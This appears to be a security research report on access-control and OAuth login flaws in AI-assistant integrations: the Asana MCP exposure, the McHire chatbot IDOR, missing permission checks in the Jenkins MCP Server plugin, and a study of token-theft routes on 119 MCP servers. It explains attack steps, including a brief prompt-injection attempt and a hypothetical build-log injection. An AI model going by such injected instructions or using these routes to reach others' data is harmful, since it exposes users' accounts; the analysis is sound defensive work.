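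According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), users could have seen task and project details, team information, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers.

According to SANS NewsBites, a newsletter for security staff, "incomplete access control enforcement" on the server let users reach the types of data they were entitled to see, but from other customers. UpGuard and Nudge Security both say, less clearly, that each user's own permissions limited the exposure, though nobody should have permission to read another company's projects.

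When a user requests a task list, a secure server checks that the user is allowed to read task lists and that the requested list belongs to the user's company. Based on the description in SANS NewsBites, Asana's server seems to have done the first check properly but sometimes failed at the second. Asana promised affected customers a full technical report on request, but its public notice did not explain the fault in the code.

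In the other authorization cases, somebody had to alter a number on purpose, whereas Asana's customers may have received other people's data after asking an ordinary question. Asana asked them to review the data they had obtained through the server in recent weeks and delete anything that did not belong to them. SANS NewsBites told administrators to check AI-generated summaries and answers too. That could be difficult, because an assistant can mix a stranger's tasks into a summary of the user's own, where they are harder to notice than an unfamiliar project on a web page.

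The server came back on June 17, after Asana fixed the code, and customers had to reconnect to it themselves. Asana has since released a second version and set May 11, 2026, as the closing date for the earlier test version. Asana's developer guide requires developers to register each client program in advance, and those programs' tokens work only with the MCP server. These changes limit the damage from a stolen token and follow the protocol's advice on token audiences. They would not by themselves prevent a repeat of the 2025 bug, in which users had valid tokens for the right server.

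### McHire combined a guessed password with an unchecked number

McHire is a recruitment website that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot named Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and the shifts they can work. ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found two flaws in a few hours. (IDOR, short for insecure direct object reference, is a common name for access through an identifier that the user can change.)

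They first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia, without success. The bot seemed to choose from a fixed list of replies, so it may not have used a large language model. The case is still relevant because the flaws were in the login and the data interface around the bot, and an assistant built on a language model needs both.

The first flaw was in authentication. The login page for restaurant owners had a small link for Paradox staff. The researchers tried a very simple username and password there and gained administrator access to a test restaurant. The second flaw was in authorization. When the researchers opened their own test application, the request contained a record number of about 64 million. They lowered the number slightly and received another applicant's details.

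The guessed password gave them an administrator's account, but only at a test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox. With a proper permission check on the record number, they would have seen little of value. According to ian.sh, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the missing check without the guessed password. The missing check was therefore probably the more serious flaw for applicants.

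The records contained applicants' names, email addresses, phone numbers and answers. They also included tokens that the researchers could have used to log in to the applicants' side of the site as those applicants. The authorization flaw could therefore lead to an authentication bypass, much as in MITRE's example of the chatbot plugin that gave out an API key.

The researchers and the company disagree about the scale of the exposure. The ian.sh account gives a figure of more than 64 million applicants, which is close to the record number. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) describes the records as chat interactions, not job applications, and says that most were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. According to the company, the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained a candidate's details. Seven records are too few to show what share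 of the 64 million held personal data. On either account, a very large number of records was accessible, but the number of people they represent is uncertain.

The researchers wrote to Paradox and McDonald's at 5:46 p.m. on June 30, 2025, and the password stopped working within two hours. Paradox confirmed the following evening that it had resolved both issues, and later said in a statement that the repair took a few hours. It acknowledged that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that it should have closed the account. The company had since tightened its password rules but had not applied them to this account.

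### How much "no evidence of misuse" proves

None of the published accounts reports an attack that used one of these flaws. The strength of that finding depends on who looked for attacks and what they could detect from the logs.

| Case | Who found the flaw | Time from discovery or report to repair | Published finding on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Outside researcher | 7 days for most hosted systems | No evidence of exploitation |
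| InternalAssistant | Security testing company | Not published | Not published |
| Meta AI | Outside researcher | 29 days to a temporary fix, 119 to a full one | No evidence of abuse |
| Asana | Asana itself | Server offline the same day, back after 13 days | No sign that anyone exploited the bug or viewed the data |
| McHire | Two outside researchers | Password disabled in under 2 hours, full repair confirmed after about 28 | Only the researchers viewed candidates' data |

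CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow has no evidence of exploitation before the October patch. This statement doesn't cover the later period in which some customers had yet to install the patch. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation as of January 14, 2026, only two days after the flaw appeared in the public catalogue.

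The logs of an attack would have looked normal, as they would have in the case of the stranger who posed as Bob. Investigators would have had to notice that the conversation came through one of the vulnerable providers, or ask the administrator about it. Misuse at Meta would have been easier to spot only if Meta logged both the user and the owner of the images. Meta has not published what it logged.

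Asana offered customers the logs of their own users' activity on the server, so customers had to do part of the search themselves. UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed the data, but that finding dates from before those customers could have finished searching. Asana's assurance that no attacker was involved doesn't rule out exposure, since the bug could expose data without one.

Paradox is confident that only the two researchers used the test account, and its login records can support that. Those records are weaker evidence about the second flaw, which someone could have exploited from another McHire account. The company also says that no one else viewed candidates' information, but does not say whether it searched the requests from every other account.

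Krebs on Security (2025) reports that malware on a Paradox developer's personal device stole hundreds of passwords at the end of June 2025, including a seven-digit password that the developer had at some point used for the accounts of several large clients. The malware also took the developer's password for the company's single sign-on and a login cookie that was due to expire in December 2025. Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked. Krebs on Security does not report that anyone used them to reach applicants' data, and the theft was unrelated to the McHire flaws. But it is a further reason for caution about the company's assurances, because it suggests that one forgotten account may not have been its only problem with passwords.

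### Flaws that never become public

Five cases cannot show how common these flaws are, because nobody knows how many assistants researchers examined without finding any. Some flaws also go unpublished, so a single article could come from a researcher who tested ten products and found one flaw, or from one who found ten but had permission to describe only one.

Flaws are also more likely to come to light at some companies than at others. Meta pays for reports, which gives researchers a reason to examine its products and tell it what they find. Paradox had no public contact for security reports and announced a reward programme only after the incident. Carroll and Curry had to email people there more or less at random, and a less persistent researcher might have given up. AppOmni, Praetorian and AppSecure all sell security services and gain publicity from striking discoveries, so less dramatic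 flaws in little-known products are probably underrepresented.

Some flaws leave hardly any public trace even when a company handles them responsibly. The Asana case is known because the company notified its customers. Its public status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the twelve-day shutdown as "MCP Maintenance", so a reader who saw only those updates would not have known there had been a security problem. Praetorian published its findings without naming the company, so users of InternalAssistant cannot tell from the article that it concerns them.

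Published cases also depend on where researchers choose to look. None of these five involves a plugin login flaw that lets an attacker trick the OAuth process into handing over another user's token. No attacks are known in these cases, but attackers do target assistants. *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (Krebs on Security, June 2026) reported on a flaw that attackers had found and used.

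Companies can overlook such flaws even when they pay for regular testing. Paradox says none of its penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, had found the unchecked record number. Carroll and Curry noticed it soon after logging in, by looking at the request that loaded their own application.

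## Build-automation plugins: what the Jenkins security advisories show

Jenkins is an open-source server that builds, tests and deploys software, and plugins supply many of its functions. The Jenkins project publishes advisories on flaws in these plugins, including unfixed ones, and often names the permission an attacker would need. One plugin is an MCP server, which lets an assistant start jobs in Jenkins and read their settings.

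### What Jenkins holds and who may use it

A Jenkins installation has a central server, the controller, which stores the settings and gives work to other machines, called agents. A job is a user-defined task, such as fetching a program's latest source code, compiling it, testing it and copying the result to a live website. One run of a job is called a build. Teams often define a job with a script, called a Pipeline.

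Jenkins needs credentials for these tasks because it has to log in to the code repository, the company's cloud account and perhaps the servers that the company's customers use. It stores the credentials centrally and lets plugins use them, so a developer can deploy a program without seeing the password. But a flaw in one plugin can expose credentials that an administrator stored for a different purpose.

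Jenkins names each permission after the thing it covers and the action it allows. An "item" is usually a job.

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Overall/Read | Opening Jenkins and seeing its basic pages |
| Item/Read | Seeing a job and the results of its builds |
| Item/Extended Read | Seeing how somebody has configured the job, without changing it |
| Item/Build | Starting a build of the job |

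Two stronger permissions are Item/Configure, for changing a job, and Overall/Administer, which covers the whole server.

According to a September 2 advisory (Jenkins, 2026), builds run by default as SYSTEM, an internal account with no restrictions except those that individual plugins add. A deployment job therefore runs with Jenkins's authority instead of that of the person who started it, which makes Jenkins a potential confused deputy. The Item/Build permission determines who may start builds.

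### A replayed login and an unchecked tool

The advisory of October 29, 2025, contains a clear example of each kind of bypass. The authentication flaw, CVE-2025-64131, was in the plugin for SAML, a standard for company-wide login. The user logs in at the company's identity provider, which sends Jenkins a signed statement of the user's identity through the user's browser. Jenkins checks the signature and opens a session.

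The signature proves who issued the statement, but a copy of the statement has the same valid signature. To block copies, the receiving program has to record which statements it has accepted. The SAML plugin kept no such record. According to Jenkins (2025), an attacker who obtained information about a user's login exchange could replay it and log in as that user. The repaired version records past logins and rejects repeats.

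CloudBees (2025), which sells a commercial version of Jenkins, published the details behind the severity rating. The attacker needs no account and gains extensive access if the attack succeeds, but the attack is complicated and depends on something the victim does. Together, these ratings give a score of 7.5 out of 10. CloudBees also told customers who run controllers in its high-availability mode that they needed a further update for the fix to work. This is probably because several copies of a controller share the work in this mode, and each needs a record of which logins the others have accepted.

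The authorization flaw, CVE-2025-64132, was in the MCP Server plugin. Three of its tools left out a permission check.

| Tool | What a caller could do | Permission the tool should have required |
|---|---|---|
| triggerBuild | Start a build | Item/Build |
| getJobScm | Read a job's source-code repository settings | Item/Extended Read |
| getStatus | Read the names of the cloud services that Jenkins uses | Overall/Read |

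Suppose Carol, a tester, has permission to view the job that deploys her company's website (Item/Read) but not to start it (Item/Build). On the Jenkins web pages, she can see when the site last changed, but Jenkins blocks her from deploying it again.

Carol connects an assistant to the MCP Server plugin under her own account and asks it to deploy the website. The model generates a triggerBuild call with the job's name, and the host attaches Carol's credential. Jenkins correctly identifies her. The plugin finds the job because Carol has Item/Read, then queues a build without checking whether she has Item/Build. Under the default settings, the build runs as SYSTEM and deploys the site with credentials that Carol can't use herself.

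In terms of the overlap rule, starting this job is in S, the actions that Jenkins can perform, but not in P(u), the actions that Carol may perform. The mistake is easy to miss because the lookup fails for any job that Carol cannot see. A developer who tests the tool from an outsider's account will therefore see the call fail, as it should. The missing check shows up only in a test from an account that may see the job but not start it.

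Carol could not use this flaw to rewrite the job, so she could deploy only what the job was already set up to deploy. She might still release unfinished code at a bad moment. An honest user could do the same by accident if the model started a new build to help answer a question. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-64132* (2025) records the flaw as missing authorization, with a severity of 5.4. The same score applies to servers where a build only runs tests and to servers where it changes a live product.

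CloudBees reports that the fix first came out on September 25, 34 days before the advisory, and that its own October 15 release included it. Administrators who updated promptly therefore had the fix before most people knew of the flaw.

### Another tool without a check

On June 24, Jenkins (2026) disclosed a similar flaw in the same plugin, CVE-2026-57300. Users can rerun an earlier Pipeline build with changes to its script, and the getReplayScripts tool returns the script for this purpose. The tool required only the Item/Read permission when it should have required Item/Extended Read. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57300* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 4.3 and describes the exposure as limited to jobs the attacker could already access. A script may still reveal server addresses, deployment steps and the labels of the credentials it uses.

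This was the same permission that getJobScm had failed to check. Jenkins describes both repairs as checks added to the affected tools, which works only if someone notices every tool that needs one. A plugin could instead require each tool to declare the permission it needs, and refuse to run any tool that declares none. If a developer forgot the declaration, the plugin would block legitimate users, who would complain, rather than let in unauthorized ones.

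A CloudBees employee found the first flaw. Two people independently reported the second, so it was probably not very hard to find. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Io.jenkins.plugins/Mcp-Server package* lists only these two advisories for the plugin. Four tools in one plugin are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a developer can fix this kind of fault in some tools and leave it in another.

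### Login plugins that accepted the wrong person

The simplest authentication failure in the Jenkins record is CVE-2025-47889, from May 2025. It affected a plugin for logging in through WSO2, a maker of identity software. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records that the plugin accepted login claims without validating them. An attacker could log in with any password and any username, even one that did not exist. An attacker who entered an administrator's username would presumably have gained that administrator's permissions. WA SOC's *Jenkins Critical Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, gives a severity of 9.8 and reports that no fix was available. Only controllers that used this plugin for login were at risk.

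The Bitbucket OAuth plugin lets users log in to Jenkins with an account from the code-hosting service Bitbucket. Jenkins (2023) disclosed two flaws in it on January 24. In CVE-2023-24427, the plugin kept the browser's existing session after login instead of starting a new one. An attacker could prepare a session, trick an administrator into logging in with it, and then use it with the administrator's rights. In CVE-2023-24428, the plugin left out OAuth's state value, so an attacker could trick users into logging in to the attacker's account.

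Neither flaw involves the password check. In the first case, the administrator logs in correctly, but the attacker already holds the session that the login authenticates. The advisory lists the session fault in four other login plugins and the missing state value in two of them. Jenkins itself had a version of the session fault in its "Keep me signed in" feature until September 2026.

An authorization failure can also let an attacker bypass authentication. The SAML plugin stores a file that describes the identity provider Jenkins should trust. According to Jenkins's September 2026 advisory, a user who submitted certain forms could make the plugin overwrite this file, because the code did not check whether the user was an administrator (CVE-2026-84668). An attacker could substitute a file describing an identity provider they controlled and log in as anyone. These logins would pass Jenkins's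 signature check because it would use the details in the attacker's file.

Other flaws arose because software relied on a name to identify a person or group. Like the email addresses that ServiceNow accepted, a name does not prove who is making a request. The plugin for Microsoft Entra ID, a company login service, granted permissions by a group's unique identifier and also by its display name. Groups can share a display name, so someone able to create a group with the same name as a privileged one could gain its permissions, even if the administrator had entered only the identifier (CVE-2026-84672). In an advisory of August 5, Jenkins (2026) described a related fault in the main program, which treated some unusual letters, such as the Turkish dotless "ı", as equal to ordinary ones when it compared usernames. Under some login systems, an attacker could create a lookalike account and impersonate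 an existing user.

### How many of the flaws are permission failures

The October 2025 advisory covers 20 CVEs, 6 of them for missing permission checks. The June 2026 advisory covers 28 CVEs, of which 9 are for missing permission checks and 1 is for an incorrect check. The August 2026 advisory also includes permission-check flaws.

| Advisory | CVEs | Missing or incorrect permission checks | Affected plugins with no fix at publication |
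|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | 20 | 6 | 11 of 13 |
| June 24, 2026 | 28 | 10 | 4 of 18 |
| August 5, 2026 | 23 | 9 | 11 of 16 |

Together these make 25 of 71, or about 35%. The count leaves out cross-site request forgery, passwords stored in readable form, and two August flaws that allowed users to use credentials reserved for the server's own settings, so a broader definition of authorization failure would give a higher share.

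Most of the missing permission checks belonged in small functions that support a settings page by filling a menu or testing a connection. Even if ordinary users can't open the page, anyone who can send requests to Jenkins can call these functions unless the plugin checks their permissions. PortSwigger's hidden tools have the same weakness, since they still run for anyone who calls them by name.

Jenkins rated all 25 flaws as medium, but some are worse in combination. The Publish to Bitbucket plugin had one function that showed the identifiers of stored credentials to anyone with Overall/Read permission (CVE-2025-64148). The identifiers are labels and do not contain passwords. A second function would connect to any web address the user chose, using any credential whose identifier the user supplied (CVE-2025-64150). An attacker could look up an identifier, direct Jenkins to a server they controlled,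 and record the credential Jenkins sent. Both flaws were unfixed when Jenkins published them. Six of the nine permission flaws in the August advisory also exposed credential identifiers.

Fixes can also be wrong. The August advisory describes a plugin for shared workspaces that had no permission check up to version 1.4.0 and an improper one in version 1.4.1. The plugin did not perform the right check until version 1.4.2.

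The 35% is a share of published flaws, so it doesn't estimate how many plugins are unsafe. It depends heavily on what people look for. A researcher known as dyingman1 reported seven of the nine permission flaws in the August advisory, one of which another researcher also found. The August figure would have been very different without those reports. CVEs also vary in scope, and the first MCP Server CVE covers three tools.

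### What attackers have exploited

Most publicly known attacks on Jenkins servers used other kinds of flaw. In 2019 an intruder broke into Matrix.org, which runs the largest server on an open messaging network. Matrix.org attributed the breach to an outdated version of Jenkins in *We have discovered and addressed a security breach* (2019). The intruder reached the production databases, which held password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords), access tokens and possibly unencrypted messages.

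The attacker got in through the Jenkins server on March 13 and moved from there to a build machine. On April 4, a team member logged in to that machine in a way that made their login key available to it. The attacker used the key to get into many of the project's other servers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Matrix Compromised Through Known Jenkins Flaws* quotes Matrix.org's list of the vulnerabilities in its version of Jenkins, CVE-2019-1003000 to CVE-2019-1003002. These were sandbox escapes in the Script Security plugin and two Pipeline plugins. Jenkins lets users with few permissions write scripts for their jobs, and a sandbox checks each operation in a script and blocks any that is not on a list of safe ones. A script that escapes the sandbox can run any code on the controller, which stores the credentials.

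A sandbox escape has the effect of an authorization bypass, because the attacker does things their permissions do not allow. The cause is different, because Jenkins may correctly allow a user to run a sandboxed script that the sandbox then fails to contain. Another permission check might let fewer people attempt the attack, but it would not fix the sandbox.

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It includes these Jenkins flaws:

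| Flaw | Added to the catalogue | Where it was | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-1000861 | February 10, 2022 | Stapler, the part of Jenkins that handles web requests | Code execution |
| CVE-2019-1003030 | March 25, 2022 | Pipeline: Groovy plugin | Sandbox escape |
| CVE-2019-1003029 | April 25, 2022 | Script Security plugin | Sandbox escape |
| CVE-2015-5317 | May 12, 2023 | Web interface | Permission failure |
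| CVE-2024-23897 | August 19, 2024 | Command-line interface | File reading that can lead to code execution |
| CVE-2017-1000353 | October 2, 2025 | Command-line interface | Code execution through unsafe data |

None of the six flaws is a failure to establish who the user is. Only CVE-2015-5317 is a plain permission failure, since it showed users the names of jobs and builds they had no right to see. The Stapler flaw is a borderline case. Its catalogue title, reproduced in thrunt's *Jenkins Stapler Web Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Vulnerability*, classes it as a data-handling flaw, but it let web requests call internal functions that Jenkins's developers never meant to expose.

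The two sandbox escapes required very little access. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2019-1003029 (GCVE-0-2019-1003029)* (2019), Overall/Read permission was enough to run code on the controller through the Script Security flaw. CISA's entry for the other escape names the wrong plugin. GCVE's *CVE-2019-1003030* (2022), which copies that entry, attributes the flaw to Matrix Project, while the original GCVE record (2019) attributes it to Pipeline: Groovy. A reader searching the catalogue could therefore identify the wrong plugin and also assume a link to Matrix.org, which has nothing to do with Matrix Project.

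The dates show when CISA added each flaw, which may be years after the first attack. Joomla's *JED Server Security Incident Report* describes how a security researcher used the Stapler flaw in May 2019 to get into a Jenkins server that deployed updates to a live website. Joomla, which makes website software, found no reason to believe that anyone had improperly accessed user data. CISA records ransomware use for only one of the later entries, CVE-2024-23897. That flaw has a severity score of 9.8, according to *CISA Critical Jenkins Flaw Exploited in Ransomware Attacks*.

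No published attack used the MCP Server, SAML, WSO2 or Bitbucket login flaws. CISA's assessments are weak evidence that none took place, because it made them so early. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the first MCP Server flaw as of the day it was disclosed, and none of the WSO2 flaw as of one day after publication. WA SOC had received no reports of exploitation when it issued its notice, but it was referring only to Western Australian government networks.

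Attackers have good reason to prefer a sandbox escape, which can give them every credential on the controller, to a tool that reveals one job's script. Misuse of the permission flaws would also be harder to notice. If Carol deployed the website through triggerBuild, the build history would probably show an ordinary build under her name, and someone would have to remember that she was not allowed to start it to spot the problem.

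On November 25, Jenkins (2026) disclosed two more sandbox escapes, one in Script Security and one in Pipeline: Groovy. The Script Security flaw remained after an incomplete fix in September. According to the Security NEXT news report *「Jenkins」の11プラグインに脆弱性* (2026), the Jenkins developers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 because the attack is complicated and the damage stays within one system, while CISA rated it 9.9.

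### What carries over to assistants' plugins

Jenkins already had a permission for starting a build, and its web pages enforced it, but the MCP tool did not. A company that connects an established product to an assistant therefore cannot assume that the product's existing checks will apply. Whether they do depends largely on where the plugin runs. The MCP Server plugin runs inside Jenkins and can start a build directly, so each tool needs its own check. If a separate MCP server had sent Carol's request through Jenkins's ordinary interface with her own credential, Jenkins would have refused it, as it did when she used the web page.

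The flaws in menus and connection tests are also relevant to assistants, which often have to look things up before they can act. Their plugins therefore need many tools that list, search or report. Developers may give these tools less attention than tools that change something, and three of the four faulty tools in the MCP Server plugin only returned information.

Permissions are easier to check in Jenkins than in most assistants' plugins. The logged-in user and the list of permissions are in the same program as the tool, so triggerBuild only had to check whether Carol had Item/Build. The payroll plugin has a single company key, so it would have to get the equivalent information from another system. The session and replay flaws, however, could occur in any assistant that handles logins the same way.

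The sandbox escapes matter mainly for plugins that run code written by a user or a model, since a tool that fetches a payslip has no sandbox to escape. Jenkins is a discouraging precedent for tools that do run code, because researchers were still finding ways out of its sandbox more than seven years after the Matrix.org breach.

These advisories do not cover prompt injection. If an attacker planted instructions in a build log to make the model start a deployment, a working permission check in triggerBuild would block the call for a user who lacks the Item/Build permission, but not for a release manager who is allowed to deploy the website.

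## Tests of live logins: how an attacker obtains another user's token

Several of the Jenkins login flaws let an attacker use someone else's session or signed statement. On a remote MCP server, an attacker would want an access token. Even a server that checks every token correctly will serve an attacker who holds another user's token, so its security depends on the login that issues the tokens. In their May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues tested this login on 119 running servers and confirmed at least one flaw in each.

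### The login step by step

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to work with documents she keeps at an online service. She adds the address of a remote MCP server to the assistant's settings, and the assistant's MCP client sends that server a request without a token. The server rejects the request with code 401 and points the client to its authorization server, which will log Alice in and issue the token. The client then fetches the authorization server's details in a step called discovery.

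The client now needs a client ID. With dynamic client registration, it sends the authorization server a name, perhaps a logo, and at least one return address, and immediately receives an ID. The return address, which OAuth calls a redirect URI, is where the authorization server will send Alice's browser after she approves access. For an assistant on her laptop, the return address is usually on the laptop itself.

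The client then opens a link to the authorization server in Alice's browser. The link contains the client ID, the return address, a state value and a PKCE challenge. Alice logs in and sees a consent page, which should name the program asking for access and show where the result will go. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser to the return address with an authorization code. The client exchanges the code for an access token in a request that does not pass through the browser.

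Codes can leak on their way through the browser, so OAuth has several protections against their theft and misuse. The authorization server should accept the return address in the link only if it exactly matches one registered for that client. Otherwise an attacker could take a link for a well-known assistant, replace the return address with their own, and receive Alice's code.

The state value protects against an attacker logging Alice's client into the attacker's account. The client puts a random value in the login link and expects it back with the code. If a code arrives without the right value, the client should reject it, because the client did not start that login. Without this check, an attacker could get Alice's client to accept a code from the attacker's own login. Her assistant would then be working in the attacker's account and might save her documents there.

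PKCE makes the client prove, with a one-time secret, that it started the login. If the secret is v, the link contains only a scrambled form of it:

c = SHA-256(v)

Computing v from c is infeasible, so a thief who has both the link and the code still cannot get a token. An older "plain" option sets c equal to v, which reveals the secret to anyone who sees the link. Assistants depend on PKCE more than most websites do because a program on a user's laptop cannot reliably keep a permanent secret of its own.

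PKCE shows only that whoever redeems the code also started the login. If an attacker wrote the login link, the attacker also chose the code verifier v, so PKCE does not stop the attacker from redeeming the code.

Many MCP servers add a second login because the documents are stored with another company. Zhou and colleagues found a second login in 81 of the 119 servers they tested. In this setup, the MCP server works as a proxy. It sends Alice's browser to the outside service and acts as the client there, always using the same client ID. According to Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, the operator gets this ID by registering once, by hand, with the outside service, whereas each assistant has its own ID at the MCP server. The MCP server must link the two logins so that Alice's approval gives access only to the client she is using.

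### Nine kinds of flaw on 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts to connect the Copilot assistant in VS Code, a code editor, to each server and recorded the web traffic. Their tool first grouped the messages into complete logins, because one session could mix the login to the MCP server with the login to the outside service. It detected some flaws from the recorded traffic alone, such as a missing state value. To test for others, it altered a request, for example by using the same code twice, and recorded whether the server accepted it. The researchers inspected the consent pages by hand.

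| Flaw | Servers affected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any return address from an anonymous caller | 114 | 0 |
| Authorization server lets a client drop or weaken PKCE | 81 | 0 |
| Consent page does not show the return address | 72 | 0 |
| Authorization server does not strictly check the return address in the link | 28 | 25 |
| Authorization server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 18 |
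| First login uses PKCE but the second does not | 12 | 7 |
| Attacker can alter a return address stored inside the state value | 7 | 0 |
| Code works more than once | 6 | 0 |
| State value is missing or predictable | 3 | 4 |

The paper reports 325 confirmed flaws in total, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335. It does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

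The tool raised 379 alerts, and the researchers rejected 54 of them after checking by hand. About 86% were correct, but the tool was much less accurate for some flaws. Nearly half of its alerts about unchecked return addresses were false, as were 18 of its 30 alerts about unregistered client IDs. By default, the tool followed a login through only five redirects and missed checks that came later. The published counts exclude the false alarms, but using the tool without manual review would give misleading results.

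The researchers also found one flaw that the tool missed, on a server that gave its PKCE settings unusual names. This puts the tool's recall at 99.7% for confirmed flaws, but there may be others that neither the tool nor the researchers noticed.

Many servers had several weaknesses. In total, 102 servers had at least one of the two flaws involving PKCE and the consent page, which means 51 had both. On those 51, users get less warning before approving a suspicious request, and an attacker who intercepts a code faces one less obstacle.

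Ordinary OAuth logins often have security flaws too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The two studies chose their samples differently, so the comparison is rough, but it makes it less surprising that every MCP server tested had a flaw.

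Some of the faults may come from shared code. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026) cites two flaws in workers-oauth-provider, a library for building OAuth logins. One let attackers bypass PKCE (CVE-2025-4144), and the other was a failure to check return addresses properly (CVE-2025-4143). A developer who used an affected version could have introduced both flaws without writing any faulty code.

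### Three ways to take over an account

Zhou and colleagues describe three attacks that would give an attacker another user's access. The first targeted a server that lets coding assistants read error reports from running software. The attacker registers a new client with a return address they control, creates a login link for that client, and persuades the victim to open it. The link leads to the genuine authorization server, and the return address exactly matches the registered one. If the victim approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret that PKCE checks. Seven of the study's nine CVEs involve this kind of registration.

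Another MCP server, which managed database projects, used a second login. It stored the return address for the first login in the state value of the second, in a form that anyone could decode and change. An attacker could start a login, replace that address with their own, and send Alice the altered link. After she approved the request at the outside service, it would correctly return her to the MCP server, which would then forward her code to the attacker.

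Developers can avoid this by keeping the return address on the server and putting only a random reference in the state value. Of the 81 servers with a second login, 40 stored such routing information in the state value, but only 7 accepted an altered version. The rest presumably signed the value or checked the address after decoding it.

The third attack targeted a server that lets assistants create, edit and delete documents in a shared workspace. Its authorization server accepted a return address that did not match the registered one, and it did not require PKCE. The attacker could create a link with their own return address and no PKCE challenge, wait for Alice to approve, and redeem the resulting authorization code without any secret. This flaw was assigned CVE-2025-69898.

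Zhou and colleagues say the stolen code was enough to obtain a token because PKCE was not required. The unchecked return address was probably the more serious fault. An attacker who writes the whole link can include their own PKCE challenge, so a server that required PKCE would still have been open to a slightly different version of the attack. Requiring PKCE is still worthwhile because it protects a code that leaks from a login Alice's own client started, but it would not have stopped the attack on the error-reporting server or fully protected the document server.

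### The limits of the test

The 119 servers came from 7,973 that Zhou and colleagues had found online. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised open registration. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates, servers they could not connect to, and 316 servers behind strict company access controls, among others. The 119 are about 11% of the servers with open registration and may not be typical of them. Servers behind company controls are harder for a stranger to attack, even if their logins have the same flaws.

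The study tested only servers with open registration, so its finding that nearly all of them had registration flaws doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. Open registration is common but far from universal, with 1,118 of 2,428 servers (46%) advertising it. Zhou and colleagues cite the fact that all 1,118 servers advertise it as evidence that developers tend to choose it by default, but they selected those servers because they advertise it.

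The researchers did not take over any real user's account. They stopped when a server accepted a request it should have refused, and tried complete attacks only in controlled environments. This was the ethical choice, but it means a "confirmed flaw" is a missing protection, which an attacker may or may not be able to use to steal a token. Most of the attacks also need a victim who opens a link, is logged in or willing to log in, and approves the request.

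In discussing the 72 consent pages that hide the return address, for example, Zhou and colleagues are mainly concerned about addresses on the user's own machine, where a malicious program could be listening for the code. But they also assume that the user's device is not compromised, and an attacker without a program on Alice's laptop would gain little from a code sent there. Hiding the address matters more when the code is going to an unfamiliar website, because Alice might have refused if she had seen the address.

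### Is open registration itself a flaw?

Zhou and colleagues count 114 servers as flawed because an anonymous caller can register any return address. Open registration is meant to let unknown programs register, so most of those servers were arguably working as designed.

Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, explains that open registration is risky because anyone can register a client with the name and logo of a popular assistant. The authorization server can't check these details, and users see the same consent page for the copy as for the original. Parecki contrasts this with a user's login, where someone who claims to be Alice has to prove it with a password or other evidence. Model Context Protocol also lists impersonation among the problems with open registration, along with databases that keep growing as clients register repeatedly.

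More traditional services are much stricter. hi120ki's *Weaponize the MCP* describes how Google requires a company name, a domain, contact details and links to legal documents from anyone who registers a client that asks for access to Google accounts. Google is this cautious because whoever controls the client receives the users' tokens.

A post on Willison's blog (2025) makes a practical case for open registration: OAuth was designed on the assumption that developers would know which services their program would use, but the MCP servers an agent will meet aren't known in advance. The post suggests that open registration may be "the most important unlock in the whole spec". Without open registration or some replacement, every assistant's maker would have to register with every server's operator.

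OAuth experts knew about the danger before this study. In December 2025, Parecki wrote in the IETF OAuth mailing list thread *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors* that OAuth's security guidance already covers attackers who register a client and use its correctly registered return address for phishing. Another participant asked whether a change to the standard could help developers avoid the problem. At least some cases are catalogued as product vulnerabilities. *CVE-2026-79786* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer security team, CERT.hr, assigns a severity of 7.1 to a flaw in the monitoring tool Coroot, which accepted any validly formatted return address from an anonymous registrant. The rating takes into account that a user has to approve the request.

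Open registration alone gives an attacker a client ID but no access to anyone's data. If the consent page warns Alice that an unfamiliar program wants access and will send the result to a website she doesn't know, she has a reasonable chance of refusing. The attack is then closer to phishing than to an authentication bypass. It becomes much more serious when another fault hides that information or removes the need for her approval.

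The 114 servers are therefore best described as having an unsafe default. Excluding them still leaves roughly two-thirds of the flaws in the study. Accepting only known return addresses would close this route, but it would also shut out new web-based assistants, which open registration was meant to let in.

### When one click is enough

Salt Security's *Salt Labs Research Shows How AI Integrations at Three Major Online Services* (December 2026) describes its research team's work on a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service where open registration combined with other faults. The companies asked not to be named. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* (2026) reports that together they serve hundreds of millions of users, though that figure does not show how many had connected an assistant.

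At each service, the attacker would first register their own client and then exploit a different weakness. One service checked return addresses incorrectly, so it could send the authorization code to the attacker's server. Another let the attacker's website submit the consent form on the user's behalf, a form of cross-site request forgery. The third applied a user's earlier approval of an official AI integration to the attacker's client. A logged-in user who clicked one link could have given the attacker access to business files, advertising tools or some payment functions, depending on the service and the user's rights.

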